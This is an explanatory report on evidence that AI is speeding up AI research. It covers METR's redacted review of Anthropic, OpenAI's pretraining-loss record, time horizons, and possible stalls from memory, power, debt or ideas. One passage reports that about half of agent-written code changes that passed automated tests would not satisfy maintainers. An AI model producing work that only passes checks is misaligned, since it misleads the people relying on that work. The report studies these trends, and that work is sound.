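Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress are very different. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, says it would be about 8 under a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which Greenblatt interprets as about 40. METR describes the surveys and interviews as consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but that is a weak test because the uplift needed for a doubling could be anywhere from 5 to 40.

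### What METR found about the three scenarios

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, took METR's finding to be that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

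Anthropic's own measurements suggest this could change quickly. The company grades its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this level covered 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. Someone still has to write the instruction, so even a much higher percentage could fit the human-directed scenario.

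On the stall scenario, METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. Its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it is not confident in the conclusion. Twelve months is also short compared with the time it takes to build power plants or chip factories, and a company could still run into a bottleneck in the second year.

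A steady pace of 1.9 would fit the human-directed scenario well, as a one-off gain from AI assistance. A feedback loop would require the pace to keep rising. One year of scores compared with one earlier period is too little data to distinguish the two. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which it gives as one reason its estimate may be too low. It also sees a significant risk that more capable models will bring even faster acceleration.

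### Problems with the index

The 1.9 figure is only as reliable as the benchmarks behind it, and some of these are close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer registers much of a model's improvement. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

Under the index's formula, a rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark implies the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a test of 200 questions, the first rise requires two more correct answers and the second about 34. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore greatly raise or lower a strong model's estimated capability. If no model can get past 98% because the remaining questions are faulty, the index will understate progress. Adding harder benchmarks reduces the problem but makes the index depend more on which tests the company adds.

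The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, so METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain about how the acceleration applies to broader ones. The bias could be large, because a model trained on automatically scored tasks will do well on benchmarks built the same way. Anthropic's progress could thus be speeding up on the abilities that are easiest to measure, with much slower gains in research judgment.

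In at least one case, however, the index seems to have missed an improvement. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, or roughly a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The newsletter guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not give it a full range of general skills. METR also says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The substitution test produced an odd result too, with Mythos 5 scoring lower than Mythos Preview.

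The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline period. METR thinks Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than the measured baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. That would leave less of the recent pace to explain, which would weaken the case that AI is responsible. It wouldn't change how fast the models are improving today or how soon they would become dangerous or useful.

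Some of these problems push the estimate up and others push it down, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 seems reasonable given them. The evidence for some acceleration is considerably stronger than the evidence for a doubling, and the evidence for how much of the acceleration comes from AI is the weakest.

### The redactions and METR's independence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it.

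METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Even the full evidence would not settle the matter, because much of what Anthropic redacted allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. This may be right, since METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration before they saw the data. But readers cannot check how much any particular piece of evidence changed the staff's minds.

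McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He believes Anthropic made the right decision, though he says the company is still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

The roadmap argument is strongest for details of training methods. It is harder to apply to information such as the overall division of credit between AI, staff and compute, which would help outsiders judge the 80% figure without telling a competitor how to train a model. A competitor might still learn something from knowing which kind of investment had produced results, though. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument both favour secrecy here, so the redactions don't show which mattered more.

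METR also discloses a conflict of interest. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but KSL reports that AI companies give it model access and tokens, in effect free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Depending on these companies for access gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with them. Even so, METR separately found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so it did not simply endorse the company's account.

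METR did its work during a dispute over how much control companies should have over such reports. The Indian Express reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators in early October 2026, although both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

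A separate arrangement gives METR more freedom. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. METR has no access to model architecture, so it may still have difficulty tracing a future acceleration to a change in the models' design.

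## OpenAI's pretraining record and other public trends

METR could publish little of the evidence behind its estimate for Anthropic, but later in November 2026 OpenAI released its own data publicly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster in 2026 than before.

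### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss depends on how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, averaged over a large sample that it did not train on:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short line of code probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.15, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.2. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the same as loss.

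In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues showed that loss falls as a power of compute. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their curves. Researchers often add a floor to the formula:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from past models. E is the floor, the loss that remains because no model could predict some parts of the text, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name. The table uses made-up values, with a floor of 0.5, an exponent b of 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.90.

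| Fall in loss | Compute needed for this step | Compute needed since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 3.8 times as much | 3.8 times |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 4.7 times as much | 18 times |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 6.2 times as much | 110 times |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 9.3 times as much | 1,024 times |

A company that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year will therefore see its loss fall by less each year. The same goes for better algorithms, if they act like extra compute. Under this law, a loss curve should flatten over time, but OpenAI's has steepened.

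### OpenAI's record

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own codebase. It tests base models, which have finished pretraining but had no further training. The third column below shows each loss as the typical probability the model gives to the correct token.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
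| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model behind the first mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki bases his forecast for 2027 on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving one problem after another. He thinks pretraining research could change in a similar way, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He grants that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

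The analogy is weakest for experiments, because a company can check a proof without a training run. The link between loss and ability also rests on hindsight, since Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss and mathematical ability could improve together just because everything about the models was improving.

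OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### METR's reading of the record

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), plots the losses of OpenAI's 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It leaves out an unreleased internal model. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

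If loss falls seven times faster, that does not mean research is going seven times faster. On the made-up curve above, starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 takes 1.8 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes 140 times as much. If the floor is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the multiples are 1.4 and 12. Nobody knows the real floor, so nobody can confidently convert OpenAI's curve into a rate of research.

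The early period looks oddly slow on either version. Amodei estimated that human researchers improve efficiency about fourfold a year, and growth in compute adds to that. If so, OpenAI's loss should have fallen faster than it did. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that had just solved its pretraining problems would also have had unused compute available for larger runs. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs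 take three or four, so there was time for further scaling, especially if runs overlapped.

gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and doesn't insist that it is true. It fits OpenAI's own account well. It also makes the ratio of seven less alarming, since a ratio can be high because the earlier period was unusually bad. If a backlog explains the fall, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used it up.

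Measurement could account for part of the change too. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the code equally well would have about 5% higher loss per token, a difference of roughly 0.045, or two years of progress at the pre-2026 pace. An uncorrected switch in 2024 would make the early line too flat and the ratio too high, but it couldn't produce a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which thezvi considers possible but doubtful.

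Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, which allows a partial check. METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. An acceleration at both companies is harder to attribute to one company's backlog, but if a backlog explains much of OpenAI's acceleration, one would expect a weaker one at Anthropic, as the data show.

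### What loss on a company's own code shows about research ability

OpenAI's codebase is a sensible test for its purpose, since much of AI research consists of writing code like this, and a model that predicts the code better will probably write it better. But the test may not show whether a model's research judgment has improved, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a program are routine. The decision to test one design instead of another might affect only a few tokens, so the average could be about the same whether or not a model had become much better at such decisions. The test also rewards a model for predicting what OpenAI's programmers wrote, including their mistakes.

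A change in training data can lower the loss without a matching gain in general ability. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. They compared the models on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would be an unfair comparison between models with different training data. OpenAI's curve has this problem, since a base model trained on more code will do better on code. If the test sample includes code written by earlier OpenAI models, later models might predict it especially well.

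Some evidence suggests that the score doesn't only reflect familiarity with OpenAI's code. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same sample, with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Direct comparisons like this are rare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that, according to Microsoft's AI chief, scores from different laboratories are not generally comparable.

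The most serious limitation is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced most of that gain. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but only the third-highest score. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

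OpenAI's direct measurements of research work are more informative than a single loss figure because they show how its agents' success varies by task. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 35% of attempts to launch one.

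### Capability scores and reasoning models

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch's index of broad capabilities nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. Scores should have started rising faster around then if the fall in loss had sped up the growth of general ability. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI's models up to 2025 improved mainly in their use of extra tokens, while its 2026 models may owe more to better prediction. General ability could therefore have kept growing at a steady rate while the source of the gains changed. The researchers present this as a possibility. If it is correct, the sevenfold figure describes one input to progress and is a poor measure of the overall pace.

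The capability scores had already sped up two years earlier. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for other models. Reasoning models also began with a one-off jump in performance.

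That pattern fits a one-off advance better than a feedback loop, but several steepening curves predicted the data almost as well, so the test cannot rule out a loop. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not targeted those conditions, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

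The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), uses the timing to question METR's finding about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's frontier did not speed up a second time, so Anthropic may have gotten the same gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

Kaplan's figures fit the first half of this explanation. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while Anthropic gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to its old rate. But reinforcement learning barely changes pretraining loss, so its late arrival would not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Something else was improving too, whether compute, data, human ideas or AI's contributions to research.

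### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore finish such a task in far less time. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

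*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, which works out to roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

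The newest estimates are the least certain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the recent pace. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. Beyond about 16 hours, one more success or failure can change the estimate substantially. David Rein of METR has stressed that the measurement is noisy.

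The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect it.

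In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

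Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work shows much slower growth. He finds that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. This result depends on the success rate chosen. A rough curve through OpenAI's four percentages puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. These horizons are much shorter than METR's, but their growth rate is not far below METR's. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the growth.

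Passing a test can also be easier than producing usable work. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for a well-known benchmark. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers.

### Discoveries, causes and signs of a stall

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Unlike benchmarks, discoveries have no fixed list of questions for models to exhaust, and there is often a record of who or what made them, as with the 3SUM algorithm that an Anthropic model found two months later. But a simple count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a famous theorem, and it can rise because more people are looking for discoveries.

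Loss curves and capability scores don't show how much of an improvement came from research done by AI. More compute can both lower a model's loss and run more AI agents, so models can improve as the use of agents grows even if the agents contribute nothing. Attributing an acceleration to AI requires knowing how fast the company would have moved with the same staff, chips and data but without AI, and none of the public data series includes that comparison.

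A stall would also look different in each series, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

| Series | Sign of a stall | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Yearly falls shrink despite continued investment | Loss nears its floor, or the company shifts effort to later training |
| Capability index | New models from all developers gain fewer points a year | Benchmarks saturate, or companies hold back their best models |
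| Time horizon | Each doubling takes longer than the last | The test has too few tasks that models fail |
| Discoveries | The rate falls back towards its earlier level | Models have solved the easier open problems and the rest take longer |

Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest possible loss, so a flattening loss curve would by itself be weak evidence of a stall. For example, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from minutes to hours over roughly the same period.

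## What could make progress stall: compute, energy, money and missing ideas

AI companies improve their models by adding compute and by finding better algorithms, so a slowdown in one doesn't necessarily stop progress. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to train the same model with its old methods. The first row of this table describes a company that doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms four times as efficient every year. The last column counts doublings of effective compute.

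| Compute grows each year by a factor of | Efficiency grows by a factor of | Effective compute grows by a factor of | Pace compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4.8 | 75% |
| 1 (no growth) | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9% |

If its compute stopped growing, the company would keep two thirds of its pace as long as its researchers continued to find improvements as quickly as before. They probably couldn't do so for long, because experiments also need compute and each improvement is harder to find than the last. A shortage of chips, power, money or ideas could therefore start moving the company down the table.

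### Memory, packaging and power

An AI chip needs very fast memory beside its processor. Manufacturers make this memory by stacking DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, and join the stacks to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. A chipmaker that runs short of either memory or packaging can't finish its chips, even if it has enough processors.

*AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026) reports that memory prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 as the largest manufacturers turned to supplying data centres. The market research firm IDC estimates that by December, multiyear contracts and AI orders took up about half of the industry's available capacity, and it expects no relief before the second half of 2028 (Mediasat, *IDC*, 2026). Even then, the new factories will supply AI and other servers first, because those customers pay more.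 Some cloud companies have secured supplies through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*.

So far, phone buyers have suffered more from the memory shortage than AI companies have. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. But if AI already uses half of all memory, outbidding every other buyer would only double its supply. After that, further growth would depend on how fast manufacturers built new factories and whether engineers found ways to use less memory.

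Electricity is a slower constraint. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The projection allows for shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, which the agency expects to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

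The IEA tracks 93 large sites built for AI. Their capacity rose about tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 170 gigawatts by 2028. All the world's data centres now have about 120 gigawatts, and the IEA expects them to add only another 120 by the end of the decade, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports. If that forecast is right, growth at the AI sites will have to slow a great deal.

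The 93 sites give an exaggerated picture of the change because they had almost no capacity two years earlier. The world's stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, or 60% to 80% a year. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, so compute can grow faster than power use.

Grid connections may be the hardest part to speed up. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". A large data centre can take a few years to build, but new transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Some companies avoid the wait by running jet engines on site as generators, though turbine blades are now scarce too.

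All this is good evidence that compute will grow more slowly by the end of the decade, but not that it will stop growing. An early sign of a physical limit would be finished data centers without chips or power while the price of renting compute rose.

### Borrowed money and Nvidia's profits

Cloud companies pay for data centres well before customers' fees cover the cost, and they increasingly borrow the money. Lenders will finance new buildings and roll over old debts as long as they expect AI revenue to grow. If they lose confidence, construction can stop even where chips and power are available.

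In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one place more likely to spread. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. That is over twice the previous year's figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. With leases, guarantees and other off-balance-sheet commitments, these companies' total exposure is more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

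In "circular" deals, the same companies are each other's suppliers, customers and guarantors. For example, a chipmaker might guarantee a loan that a customer spends on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker books a sale, but if the customer fails, the chipmaker loses a buyer and has to pay the debt. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has backed other companies in its supply chain often enough for critics to talk of a "Bank of Nvidia".

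Nvidia's results show no shortage of money yet. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. It earned $65.3 billion in profit and expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Growth this fast also means that the shortages of memory and packaging have not yet stopped the supply of AI chips from expanding. But Nvidia's revenue doesn't show whether its customers will earn back what they spent, which is what worries the Bank.

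Nvidia's results did not reassure investors. Three days later, its shares fell for a seventh day in a row, their longest losing streak since 2008, according to Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash*. They fell partly because Jensen Huang, the co-founder, had just resigned as chief executive. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the company's value rose by nearly $1 trillion in a day, but it lost much of that gain within the next two days, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to the future of AI research when it moves this much over who runs the company.

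Some private credit funds have become choosier about which data-centre deals they join, but the damage to other markets had been limited when the Bank of England reported, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. If funding ran out, companies would cancel chip orders and the price of compute would fall, whereas a physical shortage would raise it. Installed chips would keep working after a crash, and the surviving companies could rent them cheaply. The total amount of compute would probably stop growing for a time but not shrink much.

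### Whether AI research could run out of ideas

Companies could also have all the compute they wanted and find that it no longer helped much. This would happen if researchers had used up the gains available from current methods and nobody, human or AI, had found better ones.

Recent work on elliptic curves shows what this might look like. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions, and a curve's rank is the number of independent families these solutions form. In 2024, people raised the highest known rank from 28 to 29 after 18 years. In August 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31. This took a few days and a fairly simple prompt, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*.

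Epoch AI had listed rank 30 as an open problem in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it. But a faster search with known methods can also break a record, and the new curves alone don't show which happened. If agents in AI research relied on known methods, they would quickly exhaust the remaining gains from those methods, and progress would then slow.

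The example is only weak evidence, because nobody knows whether ranks can rise forever. If the records stopped, the reason might be that no curves of higher rank exist. Other mathematical results from the same autumn point the other way. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single internal model, which had tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one prompt each. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate computer-checked proofs, hours apart, of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the proofs rule out any fast method for a certain calculation on large tables of numbers. The more famous P versus NP question, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, is still open.

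This makes it hard to argue that AI can only improve on what people have already found. A shortage of ideas remains more plausible in AI research, where testing a new method is expensive. The sign of such a shortage would be compute that keeps growing at several companies while all their models improve less and less.

### A sudden loss of chips or electricity

A war, an export ban or a disaster at a few factories would reduce the compute that companies have or expect to get, whereas an ordinary shortage only slows its growth. The supply chain has little spare capacity. For example, the three companies that lead the memory market, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had sold nearly all their capacity by early 2026.

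Smaller disruptions are already common, though two recent ones have not halted the growth of AI. In late November the US government put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a blacklist that bars it from buying advanced AI chips. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns*, the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices for long enough that the Bank of England described it as a prolonged supply shock.

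If a company's compute normally doubles every year, losing half of it sets the company back a year. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, uses a formula in which research speed is proportional to compute to the power 0.45, so halving compute would slow research by 27%. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because the AI agents that do much of the work run on the same chips. The company would catch up later as long as the chip factories survived. If they were destroyed, replacing them could take years, and progress might stall.

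Such an event may come without warning, but governments can measure exposure to it by asking how many suppliers a company depends on, where they are and how long its stocks would last.

### Earlier predictions of a plateau

In November 2024, news reports suggested that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss later supported much of this, but reinforcement learning kept making the models more capable, and the loss fell steeply in 2026.

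A second prediction concerned creativity. In February 2026 the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams said that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap", at least for the moment (Harvard Gazette, 2026, *When you do the math, humans still rule*). She and ten colleagues had given AI companies ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. By June the best model could solve six or seven of the ten problems in a second batch (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed four months later.

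In both cases the sceptics described the models of the time fairly, but they mistook a limit on one method, or on one generation of models, for a limit on AI. The next prediction of a stall could still be right, because each depends on a different obstacle. A new training method got companies past the slowdown in pretraining, but it wouldn't fix a shortage of power lines.

### What today's sceptics argue

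The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

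Their prediction depends on separating three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people adopt the products and change how they work. In his slide talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Adoption can be slow even when a product costs nothing to try. O'Reilly cites figures from Sam Altman showing that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

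This is a forecast of slow effects, and it could be right even if the models improve quickly. It becomes an argument for a stall when combined with the debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) from July notes that forecasts of AI earnings depend partly on "the pace at which AI is adopted across the economy". If companies in other industries take 20 years to reorganise around AI and the loans fall due in five, the money could run out long before the revenue arrives. This seems the most credible route to a stall, because each step is ordinary and none requires AI to reach a technical limit.

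The essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the view. A better objection is that slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research, because the most important users in that field work for the company that makes the model. Anthropic's staff handed most of their coding to Claude in little more than a year. This objection counters the claim about self-improvement but not the financial argument, because Anthropic's own use of Claude brings in no revenue to pay for data centres.

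Other sceptics point to what AI still can't do alone. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and can't yet perform any 2022 job from end to end. If Chollet is right, full automation is some way off. But an AI company can move quickly with people supervising, so his observation fits human-directed acceleration at least as well as stalled progress.

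*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, responded to the Anthropic essay by pointing to "data and compute bottlenecks". METR later found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but it looked only 12 months ahead, and the IEA expects supply shortages to last for years.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

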